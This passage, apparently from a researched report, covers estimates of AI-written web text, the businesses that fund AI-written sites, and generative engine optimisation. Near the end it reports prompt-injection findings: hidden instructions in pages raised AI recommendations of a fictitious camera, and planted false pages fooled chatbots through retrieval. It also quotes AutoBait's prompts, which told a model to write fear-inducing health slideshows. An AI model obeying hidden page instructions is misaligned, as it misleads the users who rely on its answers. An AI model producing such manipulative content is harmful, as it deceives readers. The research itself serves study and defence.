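The second detector, Binoculars, did little to settle this. In recent crawls, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, although it had caught 36% to 73% of AI texts in the researchers' English test sets. Either most of Open Pangram's flags are wrong, or Binoculars works badly on real web pages.

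The second explanation seems more likely. In a study that also used Binoculars, He and Govindan found that cheap open detectors fail on text from the newest models. Dolezal's group found that Binoculars had trouble with text from Claude, and that its detection rate fell by 11 percentage points when they put the same AI text inside a web page's code.

Pew Research Center has some evidence that the rise is real. It ran 62,370 pages through two detectors, Open Pangram and the paid Pangram 3.3, and both showed a similar rise. Pangram 3.3 flagged almost no pages from before ChatGPT. The detectors agreed on 96% of pages, though two detectors that each flag few pages will agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same company made both detectors, so they may make the same errors.

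The corrected figures probably still include some false positives, since the estimate for December 2021 is 1.9% and the real share was presumably close to zero. Other errors lower the estimates. For example, the two detectors tend to miss the same AI texts, so the model overestimates the chance that a page is human-written when both detectors label it human.

A reasonable central guess is that AI wrote a fifth to a quarter of crawled pages with a substantial amount of text, though about 15% wouldn't be very surprising.

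### Why Pew found a third as much

Pew and Visokay's group used the same archive and the same detector. For English pages, however, Pew reported 10% and Visokay's group 32.8%.

Pew drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. It ran an AI detector on the plain-text file Common Crawl makes for each page, which contains all the page's text, including menus and footers. It didn't correct for the detector's errors.

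The largest difference between the two studies is probably how they treat short pages. Visokay's group excluded the 42% of pages that had little or no main text, such as login screens and lists of links. Pew's methodology mentions no minimum length, so those pages count as part of the web, and a detector will rarely flag them. If none of them contains AI text, the 32.8% rate among the remaining 58% of pages works out to 19% of all English pages.

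Language may matter too, because the 32.8% covers only pages entirely in English. Common Crawl labels many other pages as English plus another language, sometimes just because of a menu or footer, and AI text is less common on these mixed-language pages. Pew doesn't say whether it included them. If it did, the comparable figure from Visokay's group would be 27.6%, or 16% after adding the short pages.

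| English pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|
| English only, at least 500 characters of main text | 32.8% |
| Adding pages that mix English with another language | 27.6% |
| Adding pages with less main text, assuming none is AI-written | 16.0% |
| Pew's flagged share | 10% |

On these assumptions, the choice of pages explains about 17 of the 23 points between the two results. The other six could come from AI pages that Pew's method missed. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in Pew's samples. If the true share of AI pages were 16%, detecting about 57% of them and wrongly flagging 1% of the other pages would give a flagged share of 10%. Open Pangram detected 72% of a standard test set of fully AI-generated English text, and that rate would give a flagged share of about 12%.

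Pew's sensitivity was probably lower than in the tests. A human-written menu and footer around an AI-written article might pull the score for the whole page towards human. Pew's threshold may also have been stricter. On old English pages, Visokay's settings produced a false-positive rate of 4.5%, or about 3% after weighting by link tier, still around three times Pew's. Settings that produce fewer false positives usually miss more AI text. Nobody has run both methods on the same pages, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributes.

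Visokay's group also tried to reconcile the two results. They estimated that the detector would have flagged 13% to 19% if they had counted all English pages and skipped the text extraction. They wrote that this range "brackets" Pew's result, but Pew's 10% is below the range, which leaves three to nine percentage points unexplained.

The two studies agree more closely on which parts of the web have more AI text. Both found about twice as much on .com as on .org, and much less on .edu and .gov. Pew's figures for the smaller categories are uncertain, though. Its 0.8% for .gov in early 2026 represents about five flagged pages out of 669.

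The estimate by Visokay's group is the more relevant of the two for training data. Developers also extract the main text and throw away very short pages, so a corpus starts from a set of pages similar to the one the group studied.

### Newly published pages

The AI share is much higher among new pages than across a whole crawl, which includes many pages older than ChatGPT. Pew could find a publication date for only 10% to 15% of pages. Among those dated after ChatGPT's release, about 35% showed signs of AI. Dated pages are more likely to be news or blog posts than, say, product listings, so the 35% figure doesn't represent all new pages.

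Dolezal and colleagues also got 35%, using a different method. They drew monthly samples of up to 10,000 web addresses first saved between August 2022 and May 2025 by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps copies of web pages. They took one page per website and scored its longest paragraph with Pangram's paid detector. They didn't correct the results for detector errors, but in their own tests the detector made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words.

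The sample takes one page per website, so a newspaper with a million pages counts as much as a hairdresser with five. Visokay's group found more AI text on less-connected sites, so sampling this way probably raises the estimate compared with counting all new pages. But a page that the Archive first saved in 2025 may have been online for years. Old pages like that were probably written by people, so including them lowers the estimate.

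Graphite counted only articles. It ran 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, through three commercial detectors. An article counted as primarily AI-generated if the detector classified most of its text as AI-written or AI-assisted. For GPTZero, Graphite instead used the overall classification and counted "mixed" as AI. The average share of articles counted as AI-generated across the three detectors was 36% a year after ChatGPT's release, 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026.

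Detector errors hardly affect this result. Graphite measured false positives on articles from before ChatGPT and false negatives on 6,000 articles that it had generated with recent models. Both averaged under 2%, and correcting for them with the Rogan–Gladen formula changes the figure from 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite didn't test AI drafts that a person had rewritten. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that many articles now mix human and AI writing, which makes any sharp division between the two somewhat artificial.

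Graphite's selection of pages probably matters more than its detectors. It included only pages with article markup, code that identifies a page as an article to search engines. Publishers who want search traffic have the most reason both to add this markup and to publish a lot of cheap articles. AI could therefore have written half of the articles with this markup but a smaller share of all new pages.

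The AI-written share of Graphite's articles levelled off at about 50% in early 2025, while Visokay's group found the AI share of the whole crawl rising faster than before. If the AI share of all new pages had also stayed at half, the share in the crawl would have risen towards half more and more slowly. But articles are only part of the web, and AI use may have kept growing on product pages and small business sites after it levelled off in articles. Site owners may also be using AI to rewrite old pages, which would raise the share in the crawl without adding any new articles. Some of the recent acceleration may also be detector drift, which Visokay's group couldn't rule out.

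Pew also counted some habits of AI writing without using a detector. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes per 10,000 words rose from 5.8 in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, and phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Use of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled by early 2024 but has barely changed since. These counts can't be converted into a share of pages written by AI, because people pick up these habits too and newer models may have dropped some of them. But they confirm that writing on the web has changed in the direction the detectors suggest.

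### What the estimates leave out

None of the four groups measured the quality of the AI text, though Dolezal and colleagues came closest. They used a language model to pick out factual claims from the pages and paid 50 people to check them. Months with more AI text didn't have a significantly higher share of false claims, but with only 33 monthly samples, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The AI-written pages were more alike in meaning than the human-written ones, with an average similarity score 33% higher, and their tone was much more positive.

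The estimates also don't show who paid for the pages or whether most of the AI text on .com is there to carry ads. The two least-linked tiers, where most of the growth happened, include sites for a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor and a German hair salon. Businesses like these publish websites to attract customers, and many of their sites probably show no ads.

The share of AI text in a finished training corpus also depends on which crawls the developers used. Based on the growth rates that Visokay's group reported, about 11% of pages had AI text in January 2025 and about 2% in February 2023. The 2% is roughly the level of leftover error, so RefinedWeb, which stops in February 2023, should contain very little AI text. If a developer pooled all 71 crawls in the study equally, about 7% of the pages would have AI text.

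Fewer than 20 of the 104 crawls behind Olmo 3's web training data came after ChatGPT's release. The same calculation gives an AI share of 1% to 2% for that data before any filtering. Removing duplicates would raise the share, because an old page may appear in dozens of crawls and a page from 2024 in only a few, but the share would probably stay below 10%.

Quality filters could raise or lower the share of AI text in a corpus. AI text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones, so a rule that discards short pages tends to increase its share. He and Govindan scored only pages that had passed Dolma's quality filter, and still found that 20.9% of the sites in Common Crawl's 2026 crawls were AI-dominant. That is a share of sites, not pages, so it can't replace a direct count of the AI-written pages in a corpus.

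Researchers have directly measured AI-written text in Wikipedia, which many developers add to their training data. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English articles. Correcting for false positives with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true share of at least about 4%, and more if the detectors missed any AI-written articles. The flagged articles were usually of lower quality, and many promoted their subjects. New articles are a small part of Wikipedia, so the share across the whole encyclopaedia was much lower.

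Developers who want their models to have recent knowledge have to use recent crawls, where a much larger share of pages contain AI text. Before filtering, a corpus made only from the August 2026 crawl would have AI text on about a quarter of its pages, or about a third if it included only English pages.

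## What pays for AI-written websites

Ads could plausibly pay for most AI-written websites, since AI articles are cheap to produce and ad auctions are automatic. Early evidence pointed that way. In *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025) ran a detector over 10,232 sites from Bing's search results and classed 1,019 of them as AI-written. They noted that many of these seemed to be generic blogs with lots of ads and made-up authors.

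Their follow-up, *DeGenTWeb*, covers far more sites and looks at how they make money. More than half of the AI-written sites that He and Govindan examined belong to businesses that sell goods or services, such as plumbers, clinics, online shops and software firms. About a quarter seem to make their money from ads or affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader buys something.

### Judging whole sites

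DeGenTWeb looks for AI-dominant sites, where a language model wrote most of the informational prose, such as news, guides and product descriptions, with little human input. Visokay and colleagues applied a broader test to individual pages, also counting text that AI had only edited.

The detector is Binoculars, one of the two that Visokay's group used. It makes too many mistakes to judge a single web page. But if the same person or model wrote a whole site, the correct verdicts should outnumber the mistakes once there are enough pages. The procedure has five steps:

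1. Software extracts the main text of each page and keeps English pages with at least 200 tokens.
2. A loosened version of Dolma's quality filter removes pages with a lot of repetition or little real prose. The program also drops a page if more than half of its text appears elsewhere on the same site.
3. Binoculars scores the remaining pages. A site needs 15 of them, or it gets no verdict.
4. The program sorts the 15 scores and reads off the nine deciles, which are the values that 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the scores fall below.
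5. A linear classifier multiplies each decile by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the site AI-dominant if the total passes a threshold.

The deciles preserve the spread of the scores, so the classifier can distinguish a site with three odd pages from one where nearly every page looks machine-written.

To train and test the classifier, the researchers needed sites whose authorship they knew. Their human-written examples were 10,000 sites that Common Crawl archived in 2014. To make AI-written examples, they replaced the text on 1,172 of those sites. A language model summarised each page in 50 to 100 words, then wrote a new page from that summary alone. The researchers also generated 84 complete sites with Wix and B12, two commercial AI website builders.

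They trained the classifier on half of the 2014 and rewritten sites and tested it on the rest, repeating this 30 times with different random halves. In nine trials out of ten, it wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the 2014 sites. By the same measure, it missed no more than 1.5% of the rewritten sites and 2% to 3% of the Wix and B12 sites. With only one page per site, it missed up to 15.2%. It almost never flagged sites where a model had only polished human text.

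Human writing from 2014 is an easy test for the classifier because people had not yet picked up habits from chatbots. The classifier may wrongly flag a larger share of today's human sites, but this would barely change the estimates for recent sites. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human sites, a measured AI-written share of 20.9% would mean a true share of about 20%.

### How many new sites are AI-dominant

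He and Govindan drew 1.3 million sites at random from Common Crawl's archives for January 2020 to July 2026. Only 117,069 had 15 usable pages, and the classifier labelled 7.3% of those AI-dominant.

The study's headline figures are more striking, with the share of AI-dominant sites rising from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in early 2026. In the abstract, He and Govindan describe the 20.9% as a share of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026. But in their analysis they sorted each site into the half-year of its oldest sampled page, so the 20.9% is a share of only the 2,839 sites that first appeared in the sample in the first half of 2026. Most sites in the sample are older, and a far smaller share of those are AI-dominant.

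The 15-page rule probably raises the figure for the newest sites. A site that first appeared in 2026 counts only if the crawler had collected 15 fairly long pages from it by July. A model can write that many pages in an afternoon, but somebody who writes one post a week needs more than three months, so many new human-written sites would be too small to count.

Binoculars also misses text from some newer models, which pushes the figure down. The share of AI-dominant sites peaked at 25.0% among those that first appeared in early 2025, then dipped. He and Govindan suspect that people had moved to these newer models, and their tests support this. Binoculars flagged none of the 67 sites they made with Wix's website builder after its September 2026 overhaul. They also made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. Binoculars missed every site from five of the models, including GPT-6.1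 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, and most of those from Claude Sonnet 5.5. It still caught most sites from cheaper models such as DeepSeek V3.2.

Pangram's commercial detector did much better. In a test on 1,320 pages, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014, it classified every page correctly. That test cost about $100. Classifying 100,000 sites this way would cost more than $100,000, while running Binoculars on a rented chip cost about $300.

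So the study's figures for sites made since mid-2025 are probably too low. The missed sites also affect its findings about money, because some sites in the "human" comparison group must be AI-written, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Many small businesses use website builders like Wix, so the missed sites may include many that sell services.

### What the sites sell

He and Govindan compared 10,070 AI-dominant sites with 13,851 others, drawn from Common Crawl and Bing's results for how-to questions. They fetched up to three live pages from each site and searched them for ads, affiliate links and signs of the software behind the site. They detected ads with EasyList, a public set of rules that ad blockers use. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, sorted the sites by main purpose.

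In the Common Crawl part of the sample, 79.6% of AI-dominant sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9% of the others. A site counted if it showed ads or affiliate links, or if its main purpose was commercial, so a plumber's site without ads would qualify.

Sorting all the sites by purpose gives these shares:

| Main purpose | AI-dominant sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
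| Services | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| Editorial (blogs, news, guides) | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Online shops | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Affiliate content | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Online software | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Personal or organisational | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Other | 5.7% | 8.4% |

Personal and organisational sites account for nearly all of the difference. Without them, services would make up 36.4% of both groups, and editorial sites 29.8% of the AI-dominant group and 28.9% of the other. AI-dominant sites therefore resemble the commercial web as a whole, with a few more shops and affiliate sites. People who write for pleasure, or under their organisation's name, seldom have a model write for them. He and Govindan suggest that they either don't want to risk their reputation or have nothing to gain from using AI.

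The service businesses include heating and plumbing contractors, restoration firms and behavioural health clinics. Many of their sites are little more than contact details and an appointment form. A clinic might publish 30 AI-written posts about anxiety so that people searching for help will find its booking page. The posts are marketing, but the clinic pays for them and earns the money back from patients, so cutting off programmatic ad money wouldn't remove them.

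Page-level estimates can't separate these motives. Both Visokay's group and Pew Research Center found the most AI text on .com addresses, but clinics and content farms can both use those. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of how AI-written commercial pages are structured, focuses on company blogs, on the grounds that AI text is most common on pages closely tied to traffic and business.

### How many sites live off ads

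Google's AdSense, which almost any small site can join, appeared on 16.9% of AI-dominant sites and 12.1% of the others. Ezoic, another ad service that small sites use, appeared on 2.4% of AI-dominant sites and 0.9% of the others.

The pattern reverses for more selective or sophisticated ad systems. At least one of Raptive, Mediavine, PubMatic and Sovrn appeared on 3.7% of AI-dominant sites and 6.3% of the others. Some of these systems accept only sites that meet their quality standards, and others use header bidding to raise ad prices. AI-dominant sites may fail the standards, or they may be too new or too small for their owners to bother with anything beyond AdSense.

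AI-written websites also make less effort to keep their readers. Only 3.1% had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of the other sites, and the gap appeared in every category. This fits a business that earns money from single visits.

AdSense is still a weak clue to whether AI wrote a site. If 73 of every 1,000 sites are AI-dominant, as in the Common Crawl sample, then at the rates above about 12 of those 73 would have AdSense, and so would about 112 of the other 927. Only about one in ten sites with AdSense would be AI-dominant, compared with about one in 14 sites without it.

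He and Govindan give a rate for each ad system but no total for sites with any kind of ad, though two figures in their appendices allow a rough estimate. They found neither ads nor affiliate links on 1,506 of the 2,933 AI-dominant editorial sites in the sample, which leaves 1,427 with at least one of the two. Adding the 985 affiliate sites gives 2,412, or 24% of all AI-dominant sites. These sites seem to make their money by attracting readers and earning ad revenue or commissions.

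The true share is probably higher, because the researchers checked at most three pages per site and some sites load ads only after a visitor accepts cookies or logs in. Arbitrage sites also often hide their ads from visitors who arrive directly. If ads paid for all 1,506 editorial sites with no visible income, the share would be 39%. But some of those sites look like hobby projects, new sites that haven't started selling anything, or abandoned domains. Both figures include sites funded by affiliate commissions, which retailers pay outside the ad auctions, so programmatic ads pay for a smaller share than either figure.

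These are shares of sites, but language models train on pages. A plumber's site may have a few dozen pages, while a content farm can have tens of thousands. Ads could therefore pay for a much larger share of AI-written pages than of AI-written sites, though nobody has measured this. Common Crawl takes only a sample of each site's pages, which limits how many the largest farms contribute.

### One owner, many sites

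Every AdSense account has an ID that appears in the code of pages showing its ads, and sites with the same ID earn money for the same person or company. Among sites with an AdSense ID, 17.3% of the AI-dominant ones shared it with another site in the sample, compared with 8.8% of the others.

The largest group has 18 AI-dominant sites. Each covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait and a bland biography. Each site has between 8,358 and 26,316 posts, and together they have more than 290,000.

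Publishing thousands of posts about eggs can make financial sense because ads can cover the cost of the text after few visits. At one cent per article, the text of all 290,000 posts would cost about $2,900. With ten filled ad slots per page, at the 2025 prices that the ANA collected from large advertisers, the owner would recover that after about 116,000 visits, or two visits for every five posts. At the $15 per article that Demand Media offered freelancers, the text would have cost more than $4 million.

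Even a content farm this large is small next to a training corpus. If each post had 1,000 words, the group's output would be about 380 million tokens, or one forty-thousandth of FineWeb. A single owner is unlikely to change what a model learns about most subjects, though it might have some effect on a subject as narrow as eggs.

Google's AdSense team could close this group's account and stop its ad income at once. It couldn't do that to another group He and Govindan found, whose 32 sites have no ads or affiliate links. These sites look identical, run on the same code and publish generic articles about subjects such as jewellery, science and lifestyle. They all link to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to rise in search results. The articles are there to make the links look natural to a search engine, so the sites barely need human readers.

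SAPE's customers may also get more of their pages into training data, because Common Crawl gives priority to well-linked sites. Links from 32 small sites probably aren't enough to make a difference, but the network sells links from many others.

The owners of AutoBait, the slideshow network whose code was left exposed, relied entirely on ads. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, report that it had more than 200 domains, each made to look like an independent lifestyle blog, and served tens of millions of ads. At the ANA's prices, less the 25% discount for sites built around ads, the owners would earn about $19,000 for every ten million impressions.

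AutoBait's code also contains its instructions to the language model, which show how a business model can shape text. The language model had to put the most shocking slides first, inject fear, anger, shock or relief into every paragraph, and give readers something they hadn't heard before. The sample headlines mention a mole with a funny shape and a sore that won't heal. The quiz instructions call for accurate questions, but the article instructions never mention accuracy. An article with 56 slides of 50 to 70 words each would contain roughly 2,800 to 3,900 words of alarming claims, perhaps about health, which a crawler could collect as ordinary prose.

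### Old websites with new text

Many AI-written sites have addresses that existed before ChatGPT. Of the 2,470 AI-dominant sites that He and Govindan found in Bing's results, about two thirds had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. A third of those older addresses seem to have changed purpose, judging by their minimal use before ChatGPT or their lack of archived pages from 2020 to 2022. For instance, CGS.org was the website of the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies in the 1990s and later hosted generic articles on topics from weather to tattoos.

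Most of the others seem to have switched from human to AI writing. The researchers also checked for this switch on 34,172 sites in the Common Crawl sample that had at least four pages from before ChatGPT and four from after. On 14.0% of them, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written than the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, about 1% of sites met the same test.

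Sites that switch to AI writing also tend to publish faster. Among sites in Bing's results that the Internet Archive had recorded steadily before ChatGPT's release, the typical AI-dominant site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after the release as before it. For the other sites, the number fell by 30%. If archiving reflects how much a site publishes, AI-written text is growing partly because established sites are producing more of it, while human-written sites publish less.

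An old web address is valuable because other websites still link to it, so new pages there start with an advantage in both search engines and Common Crawl.

*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, an investigation for the news site Futurism (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), describes how Brown Brothers Media buys publications with a good reputation, such as ones known for covering space travel, business or parenting. The company then adds many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. These articles often carried the names of invented journalists and experts, and some were plagiarised. The company belongs to three brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown. Former insiders told the reporters that it had fired a large share of its own writers in 2024.

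The brothers started most of Brown Brothers Media's early sites themselves, including Hack Spirit and Ideapod. Harrison Dupré reports in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (2026) that the company bought more websites as it automated more of its writing. Buying a known publication makes commercial sense because it already has readers and a standing on Google.

The company claimed in 2025 that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month. If each view showed five filled ad slots, the company would earn around $640,000 a month at the ANA's 2025 prices. That estimate is probably too high, since sites like these may sell their ads for less and the company reported the page views itself.

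Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that most of Brown Brothers Media's traffic seemed to come from Google, where its articles often filled the top of Google News' "For You" page. Google gave the reporters only a generic comment during their investigation and didn't seem to take any lasting action. That appeared to change after the investigation came out. By 30 September 2026, less than two weeks later, Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least for the time being.

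The halt most likely happened because Google cut the network's traffic, as its Panda update cut Demand Media's in 2011. But bad publicity alone may have been enough. The company had already begun deleting large amounts of content when the reporters started asking questions. The pressure seems to have come from journalists and a search company, not from advertisers withdrawing their money.

### What the ad industry counts

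Companies that sell protection against AI-written sites publish their own counts, which use different definitions from the academic ones.

NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and licenses its data to advertisers, platforms and AI companies. In March 2026, it announced that it had identified 3,006 AI content farms, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 more each month (NewsGuard, 2026). A news or information site counts as one if AI produces a substantial part of its content, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. Pangram, which also sells AI detection to other businesses, supplies the detector, and NewsGuard's analysts check each result.

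About 0.66% (8,526) of the 1.3 million sites that He and Govindan drew from Common Crawl were AI-dominant. The August 2026 crawl covered 33.1 million registered domains, and the same share of those would be nearly 220,000. This rough estimate is probably low because it leaves out every site with fewer than 15 usable pages, but it is still about 70 times NewsGuard's count.

Most of the gap comes from what NewsGuard leaves out. Shops, software companies and plumbers aren't news sites, so only the editorial sites are comparable. At 29% of the total, these would number about 63,000. NewsGuard also excludes sites that disclose their use of AI. According to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, its public tracker also requires strong evidence that a site publishes without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages in its articles. Analysts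 can only confirm sites they have come across. The 3,006 sites are therefore only the confirmed cases, and the number on the web is likely to be many times larger.

Two other differences would raise NewsGuard's count. It covers 16 languages, while DeGenTWeb covers only English, and its standard of a "substantial portion" of AI text could mean less than half. The exclusions must therefore have a large effect. NewsGuard's growth also partly reflects its effort, since it introduced the new detection system at the same time as it reported the faster growth.

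Ads pay for many of the sites NewsGuard has identified, but not all of them. It attributes 358 of the sites, or 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers to spread false stories. Others carry false stories next to ads from well-known companies. In October 2025, a site called News 24 falsely reported that Coca-Cola, which wasn't a Super Bowl sponsor, had threatened to cancel its sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer. The story ran with ads from companies including Expedia, AT&T and GoDaddy.

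DoubleVerify, which checks where ads appear, tracks "AI slop" sites, meaning domains with low-quality AI-generated content. It recorded 184 million ad requests to pages on such sites in January 2026 and 834 million in September, a rise of about 21% a month (Flynn and Fischer, 2026, *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*). In the second quarter, it found more than five times as many of these sites as a year earlier, with four times the traffic.

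DoubleVerify has a commercial interest in these numbers. It launched a tool for avoiding AI-generated sites in December 2024 and now sells it as AI SlopStopper through more than 30 buying platforms. Advertisers pay the company per thousand ads it measures. Better detection may also account for some of the growth, since a better detector will find more slop even if the web stays the same.

The 834 million requests represent a modest amount of money. A request only offers an ad space for sale, and header bidding can generate several requests for one space. Even if advertisers had bought an ad for every request at the ANA's discounted price of $2.61 per thousand, they would have spent about $2.2 million in the month. DoubleVerify's revenue was $205.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $69 million a month (Rijo, 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale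 closes*). Advertisers also pay the company for many other checks, but on these figures they spend far more on checking their ads than on the slop it detects.

DoubleVerify probably detects only part of the advertising on AI-written sites. Brown Brothers Media claims 50 million page views a month, which would generate 500 million ad requests if each page had ten ad slots. All the slop in DoubleVerify's September data generated less than twice that many. Either DoubleVerify misses much of the ad-funded AI web, or it doesn't class these sites as slop, or Brown Brothers exaggerated its audience.

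The second-quarter figures suggest that the business is getting harder. If there are five times as many sites with four times the total traffic, the average site gets about a fifth fewer visits than it did a year ago. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals use AI, looked at online discussions among people who build websites for ad income. Many of them had complained of falling revenue since 2024 and were using language models to publish more pages to make up for earning less from each. One explained that raw data copied from a directory of professionals, such as their office locations and years of experience, isn't worth running ads on, but that the same data fills hundreds of pages if a language model turns each entry into sentences.

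## Marketing text written to influence AI answers

A company that makes carpet-cleaning machines could buy an ad next to an article on coffee stains, or it could publish its own article, "The 10 best carpet cleaners", and put its machine first. Developers strip out the ads around an article before they train on it, but the advertising in the company's own article stays in because it is part of the text.

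Marketing text includes affiliate lists, which recommend products through affiliate links; sponsored articles, which companies pay others to publish; and brand blogs, which companies run themselves. All of these existed before chatbots, but many people now ask a chatbot which carpet cleaner to buy, and companies want their product in the answer. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or altering web text so that AI answer systems cite or recommend something.

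### Two routes into an answer

A page can influence an answer through retrieval, when somebody asks a question, or through training, long before. Retrieval works like this:

1. The AI system decides whether to search the web or answer from memory.
2. If it searches, it rewrites the question as several search queries.
3. A search tool returns a ranked list of pages.
4. The language model receives text from those pages along with the question, writes an answer and cites some of the pages.

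Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed these steps by sending questions to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's programming interface. For each question, the model typically wrote about four search queries, consulted 26 pages and cited three. A page can affect answers as soon as the search tool finds it, so a company can see results within days.

The training route takes months because the page has to be crawled and pass quality filters before it enters a new model's training corpus. That model might then recommend the carpet cleaner without searching, though probably only if many pages recommend it. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) describes the usual theory that models recall names roughly in proportion to how often those names appear in the pretraining text.

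People often confuse influencing a chatbot's training data with influencing the pages it retrieves. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a reporter who published an invented ranking of tech journalists by hot-dog-eating skill, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. That is far too fast for training, so despite the title, the chatbots must have retrieved the page.

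In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a luxury paperweight company and spread three false stories about it. Almost every AI tool he tested used the false information. According to PPC Land, Perplexity and Grok were the most easily fooled, and a fake question-and-answer session on Reddit was especially influential. Because the company was invented, nobody else had written about it, and the false pages had much less competition than they would if they were about a real product such as a carpet cleaner.

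### Does editing a page help?

Nearly all GEO experiments concern retrieval. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues named the practice in *GEO* (2023). According to Martinez's critical survey of the field, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and had it write an answer. They then edited one of the five pages in one of nine ways and measured how much of the answer came from that page, giving more weight to text near the top.

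Adding quotations raised the edited page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, which is the source of the "up to 40%" that marketers often quote. Adding statistics raised the share to 25.2%, while stuffing the page with keywords cut it to 17.7%. The researchers did little to ensure that the added statistics were true, so a publisher who used this method carelessly could fill a page with invented numbers.

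The experiment skipped the hardest part, because the model always received the edited page. Martinez splits the chance of a citation into three factors:

Chance of citation = chance of a search × chance that the search returns the page × chance that the model cites a returned page

In one study he reviews, ChatGPT searched in 42.2% of runs. If a search returns the carpet-cleaner page 10% of the time and the model cites it in 20% of those cases, the chance of a citation is 0.422 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.8%. An edit that makes the model 40% more likely to cite the page once the search returns it raises that chance to 1.2%. The gain disappears if the same edit makes the search 29% less likely to return the page.

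SAGEO Arena, a test that Martinez describes, includes the search step and covers 171,003 documents. In this test, rewriting only the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6% less likely to be cited.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested similar edits in *C-SEO Bench*, using about 1,900 queries on product recommendations and question answering. Martinez counted significant improvements in only three of the 54 combinations of edit and subject area. Moving a page higher in the list given to the model helped much more. The gains also shrank as more of the competing pages adopted the same edit, since not every page can come first.

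Over 90 days, Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers from commercial AI systems to questions about US home internet and specialised business software. GEO guides recommend adding features such as blocks of frequently asked questions. In the home-internet data, pages with these features earned more citations, but the advantage disappeared when they compared pages on the same website.

| Recommended feature | Change in citations, comparing all websites | Change, comparing pages on the same website |
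|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema markup (labels for search engines) | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. Popular websites use these features more, and AI systems cite those websites more for other reasons.

The only kind of feature that still predicted citations was how closely a page's text matched the questions people asked. Among pages on the same site, those whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to the questions received 15.5% more citations. This favours publishing a separate page for every question a customer might ask, as search farms already do.

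Even so, page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages on the same site. A page's frequency and position in ChatGPT's own search results explained 32%. That ranking differs greatly from Google's, since 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries.

Hidden instructions to the model can work better than honest edits. Martinez reports that Nestaas and colleagues used such instructions to raise the rate at which AI systems recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The companies behind these systems have since changed their products, so the same attack may no longer work.

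Small gains in a website's share of citations are also hard to distinguish from chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) finds that the confidence interval for this share is often five to seven percentage points wide, because the same question can produce different citations each time.

### Lists that rank their own publisher first

The "best of" list, or listicle, is the most common GEO format. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) found that listicles received 35.7% of AI systems' citations to articles and other informational pages, which was about a fifth of all citations. Shopify, which sells software for running online shops, published at least 60 lists ranking itself first, and ChatGPT cited some of them, according to the marketing agency Truelogic's summary of reporting in *The Atlantic*.

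Most of the figures on how well this works come from companies that sell GEO services or tools. Wells (2026), in *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, examined 232,000 citations to software listicles for Peec AI. About 11% went to lists whose publisher had ranked its own product first, and that share barely changed over 12 weeks. Peec AI put the share for ChatGPT at 3.6%. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that citations to listicles in general fell 30% in one month. The findings are compatible, because AI systems could cite fewer listicles while the self-promotional share stays the same.

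Ahrefs' *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* describes a field test that began in February 2026. The company, which sells marketing software, published 34 pages promoting its own products on five domains and checked 9,886 AI answers. The pages helped the company at first but later hurt it.

### A network that publishes for machines

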